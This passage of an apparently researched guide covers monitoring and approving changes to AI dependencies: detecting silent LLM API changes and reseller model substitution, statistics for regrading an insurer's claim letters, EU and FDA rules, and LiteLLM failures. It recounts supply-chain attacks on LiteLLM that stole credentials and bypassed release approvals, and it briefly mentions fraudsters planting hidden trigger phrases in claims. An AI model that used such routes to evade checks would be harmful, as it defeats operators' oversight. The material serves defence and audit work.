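Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect model changes without log probabilities. They look for very short prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. They set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses, to zero, so the model should always pick the most likely token. On a tied prompt, tiny fluctuations in the calculation still make the answer alternate, and a very small change to the weights can break the tie.

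The auditor records 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later collects three more answers to each. For each prompt, the auditor takes half the sum of the differences between the tokens' frequencies in the two sets, then averages the results over the five prompts. On altered models with up to 9 billion parameters, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The best version of Gao and colleagues' test reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

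A single day's result is weak evidence of a change, because when two tokens are evenly tied, an unchanged model will give the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time. The researchers monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days, so they counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, and found eight. One matches a changelog entry from the hosting company Together AI, which redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. The method does not work on every endpoint. The researchers searched 131 endpoints and found tied prompts on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how much effort they made, and two endpoints hid the first token altogether.

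### Audits for substituted models

A company that resells access to other companies' models can save money by answering with a cheaper one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On medical exam questions, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37%, compared with 83.82% for Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from Google.

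Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint supports an identification without proving it, and that their measurements do not cover the other 14 resellers. But it was unclear who ran 15 of the 17 resellers, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. For a high-tier dependency, an operator should buy from the developer or from a partner the developer names.

An operator that has to use a reseller may still be able to reach the official service for comparison. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that compares the two services using questions at the edge of the model's knowledge. The test detected all 155 substitutions that would have made financial sense for a reseller, with no false alarms on 16 honest controls. With so few controls, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. The test in *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model calls, and it distinguished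 all 630 pairs of model versions in the experiment. A test of this kind would suit the claims assistant, whose model decides when to request a payment.

It is harder to detect a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *API-TAIL*:

1. The auditor runs the claimed model's published weights and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. The score is (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.
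2. The auditor adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of settings that shift every answer, which honest providers often choose without documenting them.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a limit, based on the claimed model's own answers under many honest settings.

An audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in charges and a few minutes on a graphics processor. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 experiments. When the answers were long, the test almost never detected one deployment of the model's previous version.

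The results also depend on the list of honest settings. When the researchers left out settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits on short answers. In the same comparison, Gao and colleagues' test had no power to detect 10% substitution, and neither did a test described in *DiFR* (2025), which ranks each answer among about 100 from a local copy. However, Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests and set their limits, so the comparison may understate their power. The insurer cannot use Mei and colleagues' test on its hosted model because the test requires the model's weights.

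### Testing whether the letters got worse

A detected change may be harmless, or even an improvement. To find out whether the letters have got worse, the insurer needs a set of test claims and people to grade the results. Suppose handlers judged 92% of letters correct when the insurer approved the model, and the insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 88%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it uses different claims for each version, the number it needs per version is

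n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ (0.92 − 0.88)² ≈ 880

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two results vary by chance. Detecting a smaller fall takes far more claims, about 3,200 per version for a fall to 90%. The insurer's record shows that handlers graded letters for 600 old claims. With a second set of 600 different claims, the chance of detecting a fall to 88% would be only about 64%.

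Reusing the same claims usually helps, because an easy claim is easy for both versions and a hard one is hard for both. Only claims whose verdict changes then count as evidence. The number needed becomes approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of claims whose verdict changes ÷ (0.92 − 0.88)²

| Share of claims whose verdict changes | Example | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% go from right to wrong, 1% from wrong to right | About 290 |
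| 10% | 7% go from right to wrong, 3% from wrong to right | About 490 |
| 18% | The two versions' mistakes are unrelated | About 880 |

The insurer's 600 claims are therefore enough if the verdict changes on no more than about 12% of them. The insurer can roughly estimate this share by running the approved version twice, since a language model's letters vary even when nothing has changed. It should also save the approved version's letters and grades, because it may not be able to run that version again after an unannounced change. Handlers' standards can drift too, so the insurer should mix some old letters in with the new ones without telling the handlers which are which.

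Testing every day also raises the chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test and fresh claims each day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives about 0.17% per day. That would raise the number of claims needed from 880 per version to about 1,780.

Operators can also use a *cumulative sum chart* (CUSUM), which Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest for tracking probabilities. It adds up each day's shortfall from the expected result, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. A run of slightly bad days can therefore trigger an alarm even if no single day would. The operator sets the limit so that false alarms are rare, perhaps one a year.

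Daily grading would also be impractical, because at five minutes a letter, 600 letters would take handlers 50 hours. The insurer could instead check tied prompts every day, and grade letters for the 600 claims once a quarter and whenever the daily check shows a lasting change. It would then use the grades to decide whether the model needs fresh approval. It should also scan every letter for unexpected characters, a check that Anthropic added to its own release process after the 2025 bugs. This costs almost nothing and can catch faults too rare for a small sample to find.

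The address-checking service is simpler to monitor because the same address should always produce the same correction. The insurer can send it 50 known addresses every morning and compare the replies exactly. Some differences will come from updates to postal records, which a person can confirm.

### Proof of which model answered

In principle, a provider could use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show which model wrote each answer without revealing the model's weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that one such system, zkLLM, took several minutes to produce each proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a busy service. Another system, TOPLOC, needs much less computation but still requires the provider's cooperation. In a third approach, the provider and the auditor share the random numbers used to choose tokens. *DiFR* explains that a trusted copy of the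 model should then produce nearly the same answer. The auditor would need that copy, so the insurer could not make this check itself.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that providers sign every answer. The signature would cover the question, the answer, the time, the model's name and the hash of its weights. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system did this. The proposal was an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and it expired on 2 October 2026.

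A dishonest provider could sign a false model name, so Sharif's design also includes evidence from the hardware that runs the model. For large hosted models, this kind of proof still appears to be only a proposal. The insurer can instead ask for a contract term requiring notice of changes to routing, filters and sampling software as well as the weights.

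## Deciding which changes are material

When an operator learns of a change, whether from a supplier's notice, a release note or its own tests, it has to decide whether to approve the system again. A *material change* is one large enough that the earlier approval no longer covers the system. A busy system can receive several changes a week, most of them not material, so the operator needs a rule that staff can apply quickly and consistently.

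### Two harmless-looking gateway updates

An operator cannot safely rely on version numbers to decide which updates to review. By a common convention, a package's maker raises the first number for changes that may break other people's programs, the second for new features and the third for small fixes. Two updates in 2026 to LiteLLM, the gateway package mentioned earlier, show the risk of reviewing only the first kind and letting the others through.

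FutureSearch, which sells research by AI agents, tags every model call with the customer task it belongs to. Its billing program adds up the cost of the calls with each tag. On 4 June, the company upgraded LiteLLM from version 1.80.5 to 1.83.14 to fix an unrelated fault. Since version 1.83.10, LiteLLM had removed tags supplied by callers unless an administrator allowed them, because a malicious caller could use a false tag to charge its costs to somebody else. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026) reports that model calls still worked and providers still charged for them, but the billing program found no tagged costs and charged customers almost nothing for more than six days. In the last 24 hours before staff noticed, the company spent $1,507.95 on 74,636 requests, none of which had a usable tag.

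FutureSearch's tests had confirmed only that the original fault was gone. Its alerts covered spending that rose too fast but not spending that fell to zero. An engineer found the problem by accident when a cost dashboard came up empty. LiteLLM had listed the change as breaking in its release notes, although only the third number of the version had gone up.

In the July case, the release notes did not even include a warning. Model providers offer *prompt caching*, which makes long conversations cheaper. If a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses its work on that text and charges a tenth of the normal price for it. In May, Anthropic's Claude Code had begun inserting system instructions partway through conversations, and some older models rejected them. A customer wrote a patch that moved these instructions to the top of the conversation, and LiteLLM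 released it in version 1.91.0 on 4 July. The patch stopped the rejections, but every moved instruction changed the beginning of the text, so the provider could no longer reuse its work on the conversation that followed.

For the customers who reported the problem, the share of text read from the cache fell from roughly 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending rose two to three times, according to Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Incident Report*. Every request succeeded and every answer was correct. The prices explain the size of the increase. Saving text to the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price, so if all uncached text is saved, the average price of input is

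cached share × 0.1 + uncached share × 1.25

This gives about 0.22 of the normal price at a 90% cached share and 0.73 to 0.96 at the lower shares, an increase of 3.4 to 4.5 times. Total spending rose less, presumably because the price of the models' answers didn't change.

LiteLLM had tested the patch with single requests, which cannot reveal a fault that appears only as a conversation grows. A customer noticed the higher bills on 6 July and reported them on 8 July. LiteLLM released a fix on 10 July.

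The amount of code that changed is also a poor guide to whether a change is material. In September, a one-line change made LiteLLM's record of failed attempts roughly double in size with every retry. LiteLLM (2026) reported that one customer's servers repeatedly ran out of memory and that a single process reached 61 GB. The fault did serious damage only when a model provider kept failing while a separate data store was also unreachable, and few tests would reproduce those conditions. In January, an error in LiteLLM's shared price list had disrupted cost tracking for some users for about 20 minutes, and that change had no version number for them to check.

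### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Regulators also have to decide when a changed system needs to be assessed again. The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which include systems for listed purposes, such as recruitment, and safety components of certain products. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

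The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines a *substantial modification* as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Article 43* then requires a new assessment, even if the system stays with its current user. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

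The European Commission's *Recital 128* is worded more broadly, covering any change that *may* affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Recitals help interpret a law but do not create duties, so a provider that replaces an operating system and can show that compliance is unaffected can argue that it needs no new assessment.

The provider makes the first judgement about whether a change is material. For most of the listed purposes it also carries out the assessment itself, although national authorities can enforce the rules afterwards. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a system it did not build if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system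 but must help the new provider.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, does not change the definition of a substantial modification in the text from the Council of the EU (2026). It does specify the help that the original provider must provide, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. An original provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use does not have to provide this help. The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for products under EU safety law.

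The insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not handling household and travel claims. If the insurer began using the same hosted model to price health policies for customers in the EU, it could become the provider of a high-risk system even if it changed no files.

The definition leaves unclear whether many ordinary updates qualify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a system that ranks job applicants. If its vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one and accuracy changes significantly, whether the change meets the definition depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it. An employer can also change the system's risks without altering code or training data, by lowering the score needed for the shortlist. In June 2026 the Commission's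 AI Office was still preparing guidelines on such cases.

Schnurr also points out that a provider can make more later changes count as planned by writing its first assessment more broadly. A company's internal approvals can have the same weakness. If the insurer approved "any model from this provider", no new model from that provider would need a fresh decision.

### The compute threshold for modified models

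Since August 2025, the Act has placed separate duties on providers of *general-purpose AI models*, such as large language models that can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover when someone who modifies another company's model takes on these duties. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The modifier's documentation duties then cover only the modification, including any new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

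Few modifiers know how much computing was used to train the original model. If they cannot estimate it either, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

Composer 2, Cursor's coding model, could be one of the rare cases above the threshold. A Cursor vice-president said that its base model accounted for only a quarter of the total computing. If that is right, Cursor's additional training used about three times as much computing as the base model, which is nine times the threshold.

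A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. If the insurer's classifier has 7 billion parameters, and the outside firm trained the adapter three times over on 181,000 claims of 1,000 tokens each, training took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is less than a thousandth of the lower fallback threshold, yet the adapter can change every decision the classifier makes. Compute is easy to count and gives legal certainty, but an operator cannot use it to judge whether the classifier's behaviour has changed.

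*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, considers the more direct approach of comparing the original and modified models' abilities or individual answers. It also discusses indirect measures such as computing and data. An operator that has test cases from its first approval can compare individual answers with fairly little work.

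### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers settle some of these questions before a change happens by including a *predetermined change control plan* in their application to market a device. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

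A predetermined change control plan has three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). Other changes may still require one under the ordinary rules.

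This works well for changes an operator can describe precisely, such as retraining a model every year on the same kind of data. It works less well for a hosted language model, because the operator can't describe changes its supplier hasn't announced.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who decides | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, substantial modification | An unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or alters its purpose | The provider or modifier first; national authorities can enforce | A new conformity assessment; an outside modifier takes over the provider's duties |
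| EU AI Act, new purpose | Someone turns a system that was not high-risk into a high-risk one | The company changing the purpose first; national authorities can enforce | That company takes on the provider's duties |
| EU guidelines, modified general-purpose model | The modification uses more than a third of the original training compute | The modifier first; the Commission enforces | Provider duties, with documentation limited to the modification |
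| FDA change control plan | A change that an authorised plan describes | The FDA, when it authorises the plan | The manufacturer follows the plan's method and tests, without a new application |

Other regimes may also apply. An operator that sells cloud services to US federal agencies should check the current rules of FedRAMP, the programme that authorises such services. One that follows the European AI security standard ETSI EN 304 223 should check the standard's provisions on updates, and one that works for a US bank should check the bank regulators' guidance on model risk.

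### Six tests for a material change

The rules in the table determine when a company has obligations to a regulator. An operator's own rule has to cover more, because a change can ruin its billing or expose its customers' records without breaching those rules. But the official rules suggest questions to ask about a change. The EU definition is based on purpose and compliance, the compute threshold on how a model was made, and the FDA's plans on what was tested in advance. The two gateway failures add the question of whether a change has side effects that nobody thought to measure.

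A change is material if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

1. *Intended function.* Will the system do a job, or serve a group of people, that the approval did not cover?
2. *Permissions.* Can any part read, change, spend or send more than before, or do so with less human checking?
3. *Data flows.* Will data reach a new recipient or place, come from a new source, or stop reaching something that needs it?
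4. *Provenance or ownership.* Has a different company made the part, has its training data changed, or does somebody new control its change channel?
5. *Measured behaviour.* Does any result fall outside a limit that the operator set before the test?
6. *Reversal.* Would the operator be unable to return to the approved version, or to another arrangement it has tested, before serious harm occurred?

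Staff can usually answer the first four questions by comparing the change with the dependency's record, which is one reason the record should include permissions and change channels. An answer of "we don't know" should count as yes for a high-tier dependency, but the owner of a low-tier one can accept a reasonable guess.

If the operator has already approved a change in its own plan, with limits and tests like those in an FDA plan, the change is not material while it stays within that plan. The plan should name the particular kind of change. Otherwise it amounts to approving "any model from this provider."

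The consequence tier determines how much work a material change requires. For the address-checking service, fresh approval might take its owner ten minutes. The operator should also recheck the tier, since a part with new permissions may belong in a higher one. The operator needs to repeat only the work that the change affects. Schnurr notes that the Commission's guide to EU product rules likewise does not ask manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect.

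Whether a change can be reversed deserves more thought than it usually gets. Reinstalling an old version does not recall the letters the new one sent, and some updates convert stored data into a form the old version cannot read. FutureSearch got its tags back by upgrading again, but it chose not to bill customers for the work they had received free. A provider may also withdraw the old snapshot of a hosted model, making it impossible to go back.

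The question about data flows would have caught the gateway update that removed FutureSearch's tags if someone had read the release notes or checked that tagged costs still reached the billing program. For the cache fault in the other update, only the question about measured behaviour would have worked, and only if the operator measured cost.

### Setting behavioural limits before seeing results

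Writing the limits down before seeing an update's results makes it harder to interpret those results to suit a preference. Otherwise, people who have waited months for the update can easily explain away a two-point drop in quality, and people who dislike it can search through the results until they find one that got worse.

For its hosted language model, the insurer could do this as follows:

1. It lists what would matter if it changed, including side effects. Its list has the share of letters that handlers judge correct, the share of claims the model refuses to process, the cost per claim, and the share of calls that reach the cost records with a claim number attached.
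2. It runs the approved version twice to see how much each result varies by chance.
3. It sets each limit according to the harm. If the assistant sends 1,000 letters a week, a fall from 92% correct to 88% means 40 more wrong letters every week. If handlers could not put that many right, the limit should be tighter.
4. It sets limits in both directions where either could signal a fault. A cost per claim of almost zero is as suspicious as a doubled one.
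5. It decides what to do about an unclear result, then has the owner sign and date the limits before anyone runs the new version.

An unclear result is common, because a test on a sample has a margin of error. Suppose the limit is a fall of four percentage points, both versions write letters for the same 600 claims, and the verdict changes on 10% of them. The margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(0.10 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

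If the new version scores one point lower, the true fall is probably no more than 3.5 points, which is within the limit. If it scores two points lower, the true fall could be as much as 4.5 points, which is over it. The insurer can then grade more letters or treat the change as material. It should not approve the update just because the test failed to prove a large fall, since a test with too few letters can miss one.

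An average can also hide the errors that matter most. A new model might write clearer letters overall but tell a few customers they have no cover when their policies plainly provide it. The insurer should set a separate limit for that kind of error, and might reasonably choose zero among the 600 test letters. It should also check household and travel claims separately, because an improvement in one can hide a decline in the other.

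For the classifier, the insurer should count how many individual decisions change between versions, as well as how many claims go to a handler. Two versions could each send 30% of claims to handlers but send different ones. A customer's doubtful claim that used to go to a handler could then go through without review, even though the total hasn't changed.

### How small changes add up

Suppose five updates in a row each reduce the share of correct letters by one percentage point. If the insurer compares each version only with the one before, every update passes the four-point limit, but the share still falls from 92% to 87%. The insurer can avoid this by comparing every new version with the one that last received full approval, using the letters and grades it saved from that approval.

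Permissions accumulate as well. Over a year, a plugin might gain access to a customer's postcode, then date of birth, then claim history. Each addition looks minor, but together they let the supplier identify the customer and learn about past illnesses. Comparing the plugin's current permissions with its approved ones shows the whole increase.

Changes in different parts can also combine in ways that checking each part separately can miss. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, a second uses that score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set ward alarms. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. Taken alone, it would probably not be a substantial modification, because a change plan covers it. But the other two systems now receive scores that differ from those their makers tested them with,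 and the ward alarms may become less reliable even though the system that sets them has not changed.

The claims assistant could go wrong in the same way. If a new adapter passes more claims as routine, the hosted language model has to write letters for harder claims than before, and more of its letters may be wrong even though the model hasn't changed. So after changing the adapter, the insurer should grade some of the letters too.

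Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic reassessment of whether a series of smaller updates together amount to a substantial modification, and warns that this would increase companies' compliance work. An operator can do something similar with modest effort. The insurer could compare the whole system with its last approved state every twelve months, or after any ten changes to high-tier parts if that comes sooner. Both numbers are arbitrary. A fixed date helps because the comparison then doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a problem.

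### Ten changes to the claims assistant

The table applies the six tests to ten changes the insurer might face. Most of these changes involve no new version of anything the insurer holds.

| Change | Deciding test | Material? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer replaces the embedding model | Provenance, behaviour | Yes | Another company trained it on other data, and all 4 million passages need new vectors. The insurer should keep the old index until the new one has proved itself |
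| The hosted model's provider tightens its content filter | Behaviour | Only if a result crosses its limit | The filter might refuse claims that describe injuries. Handlers can write those letters in the meantime |
| A larger group buys the payments company | Ownership | Yes | New people control a service that can draw on the claims account. The insurer needs to review access and contracts but has no reason to retest the models |
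| The payments plugin gains write access to policy records | Permissions | Yes | It could add a bank account to a policy, and the insurer's payment program would then accept that account |
| The gateway's maker releases a bug fix | Behaviour | No, if costs, records and answers stay within their limits | It changes no permissions or data flows, and the insurer can restore the old version in minutes |
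| The outside firm retrains the adapter with the insurer's 2025 claims added | Provenance | No, if an approved plan covers it | The plan would specify the source, the checks on the data and the limits on the results. Without one, the new training data make the change material |
| The insurer starts using the assistant for motor claims | Intended function | Yes | Nobody tested it on motor policies, which may involve injured third parties |
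| The insurer adds 3,000 passages from manufacturers already in the index | Data flows | No | The source and the access rules stay the same. The additions still count towards the annual comparison |
| The address-checking service hires a subcontractor abroad | Data flows | Yes | Addresses go to a new recipient. The service is in the low tier, so a short check by its owner is enough |
| The insurer has handlers check one in a hundred routine claims instead of one in twenty | Permissions | Yes | The classifier would act with less human checking |

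If fraudsters used a hidden trigger phrase in 20 claims, the last change would reduce the chance that a handler would see at least one of them from about 64% to about 18%. A manager might regard this change as an ordinary staffing decision, so the rule has to apply to the operator's own settings as well as to its suppliers' updates.

The plugin's new access is the most dangerous change in the table. The insurer's payment program would still work as written, but it relies on the list of approved accounts, which the plugin could now edit. Whoever reviews a new permission should therefore check which safeguards depend on the data it gives access to.

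Providers adjust filters often and do not always announce it, so the insurer could not follow a rule that required full approval for each change. It is more realistic to run daily checks and grade letters when the checks show a lasting change. A cautious insurer could still argue that any change to a high-tier model is material. A new snapshot of the model should be material every time, because the provider has also changed the training.

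### The cost of a threshold set too low or too high

If the threshold is too low, too many changes need fresh approval. LiteLLM went from version 1.91 on 4 July 2026 to 1.107 on 21 October, an average of about one feature release a week. If the insurer graded 600 letters for each release, handlers would spend 50 hours a week on the gateway alone. Reviewers with that much routine work would probably start approving changes without reading them.

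Operators may also put off updates to avoid the work, which has its own risks. FutureSearch habitually stayed a release or two behind on LiteLLM, partly because of a malicious release in March. This caution led it to upgrade to an older release series that still had the tag restriction. LiteLLM's developers had fixed that fault in a newer release on 12 May, three weeks before the upgrade.

Schnurr similarly warns that a very broad reading of "substantial modification" in the EU AI Act would discourage companies from improving their systems. His paper belongs to a project that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all of which would benefit from a narrower reading. The argument is still sound, and he combines it with the proposal for periodic reassessment, which would make a narrow reading safer.

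A threshold that is too high lets harmful changes through, and the damage depends on how long they go unnoticed. The cache fault lasted less than a week, and those affected could measure the damage from their bills. Wrong letters about insurance cover might go out for months, because many customers would believe them.

A rough calculation helps to compare the two kinds of cost. A review is worth doing if

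chance that the change is harmful × share of the harm the review would prevent × loss if nobody noticed > cost of the review

Suppose 2% of gateway updates are harmful, grading letters would prevent 70% of the harm, and 50 hours of grading cost £1,500. Grading is then worth the money only if a harmful update would otherwise cost more than about £107,000. An automatic check of costs, refusals and missing records might take £30 of staff time. Even if it prevented only half as much harm as grading, it would be worth running if a harmful update would otherwise cost more than about £4,300. These figures are invented, and money is a poor measure of what happens to someone whose valid claim is refused. But the two thresholds are far enough apart that the insurer should run cheap automatic checks on every update it can see, and save the handlers' time for changes that meet one of the six tests.

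LiteLLM adopted similar checks after the cache fault. Wang and colleagues report that it now runs realistic conversations against live providers every week, and the test fails if error rates, cache use, response times or recorded spending leave their normal range. An operator can run a smaller version with its own traffic, which is more likely to reflect whatever is unusual about its system.

The insurer will not set every threshold correctly the first time, so it should record each decision that a change was not material, any trouble that followed, and how often full reviews find a problem. Even if 30 reviews of one kind of change find no problem, up to about 10% of such changes could still be harmful. Those results may justify relaxing the rule for a low-tier part, but they are too uncertain for the gateway.

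## Approving routine updates

Most updates are not material, so they do not need new approval. Someone still has to decide when to accept each one, because a malicious release can look like a routine one. Twice in 2026, attackers published versions of LiteLLM that had ordinary version numbers and stole passwords. Some operators could have kept those versions out more easily than others, depending on how they received updates.

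### Who can push a new version

The change channel in a dependency's record, the route by which new versions arrive, is usually one of five types.

| Channel | How it works | Who can push a new version | Can the operator refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pin | The system accepts only a file with a recorded hash | The operator's own staff, by changing the record | Yes |
| Version range | Each installation fetches the newest version within limits, or the newest of all if there are none | Anyone who can publish a release | Only by narrowing the range before the next installation |
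| Floating tag | The system asks for a label, such as "latest", that its owner can move | Anyone who can move the label | Only by replacing the label with a hash |
| Supplier-pushed update | A program on the operator's machines updates itself | The supplier | Only if the program has a setting to delay or block updates |
| Live service | The supplier changes its own machines | The supplier | No, but the operator can stop calling the service |

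The insurer can pin its classifier, adapter, dataset, embedding model, index and gateway. Its hosted language model, payments plugin and address-checking service are live services.

Pinning a version number does not always guarantee the same code. On GitHub, a project's owner can move a tag such as "v1.2" to different code, so the incident report on LiteLLM and Telnyx (2026) from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, recommends pinning commit hashes instead. For packages, the equivalent is a *lock file*, which lists the exact version and hash of everything a program installs, including indirect dependencies. The command "pip freeze" does not produce one because it records versions without hashes.

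A package pinned to one version can still download updates on its own. LiteLLM's faulty price list in January affected people who had not changed their version, because the software fetched the list separately. An operator can look for such downloads by running the software on an isolated machine and listing the addresses it tries to reach.

### The March compromise of LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program call models from more than 100 services through one interface. Companies that run it as a gateway usually store the keys for all their model providers in it, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

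The March attack came through Trivy, a free security scanner. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its *release pipeline*, the automated system that builds, checks and publishes each version. According to Future AGI's *LiteLLM Compromised*, the pipeline did not pin Trivy's version. A group called TeamPCP had stolen an access token (a string that works like a password) for Trivy's code. Akamai (2026) traces the theft to a misconfigured automated job about three weeks earlier. On 19 March, the group moved 76 of the 77 version tags on one Trivy component to code that stole credentials. When LiteLLM's pipeline ran the scanner, that code copied the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI.

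Pinning Trivy to a commit hash would have helped, but pinning it to one of those 76 tags would not have. The scanner also did not need a publishing token, and running it without access to one would have protected LiteLLM even if that version of Trivy was bad.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. Both collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so it could steal secrets even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM.

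The malware was discovered because a mistake made it keep launching copies of itself until computers crashed (Trend Micro, 2026). The PyPI advisory reproduced by Openwall (2026) credits the report to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, the company that later charged almost nothing because of another LiteLLM update. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how McMahon used Claude to confirm the malicious code and find out whom to tell.

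Sources differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) gives roughly 8:30 to 11:25, nearly three hours. PyPI measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to *quarantine*, when it blocked further downloads. This figure is the most reliable because PyPI received the upload and imposed the quarantine. If LiteLLM's start time is right, the versions were available until about 13:11. An operator that searched only 40 minutes of its logs could have missed an infection. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 to check.

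Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM normally had about 1,700 installations a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all installations fetched the newest version automatically. The estimate is rough because the normal rate is an average over a week. LiteLLM's official *container image*, a bundle of the program and everything it needs to run, was safe because its makers had pinned the packages inside it.

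LiteLLM then rebuilt its pipeline. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) promised pinned hashes, a waiting period for new dependencies and signed images. The company also moved releases to a separate repository, added signed records of how it built each release, and adopted *Trusted Publishing*, which replaces the long-lived publishing token with credentials that expire quickly. These were sensible responses to the theft of a publishing token, but the next attack did not require a stolen token.

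### The October compromise of LiteLLM

LiteLLM (2026) published a detailed account of the second attack two days after it happened. It had started with a mistake five months earlier.

1. On 27 May, a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key to a tool that LiteLLM used to run AI agents. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key.
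2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. The agents only needed to propose code changes, but this token gave control of every repository.
3. The attacker ran automated jobs that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack*, found traces of these jobs in the repository.
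4. The attacker tried to make the release pipeline fetch its code from a different repository. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, gives the account name as "Berri-AI", one hyphen away from the real "BerriAI". When the change did not get approval, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions.
5. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

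The last step would normally have needed a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. LiteLLM points out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, but that would have left more conspicuous traces, which the company believes the attacker was trying to avoid.

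LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. It was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. It stayed on Docker Hub, a public store of container images, until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove it.

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Park (2026) cautions in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a Korean account of the attack, that the figure includes copies fetched by mirror sites and automated build systems, so it is not a count of infected machines. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach by 26 October.

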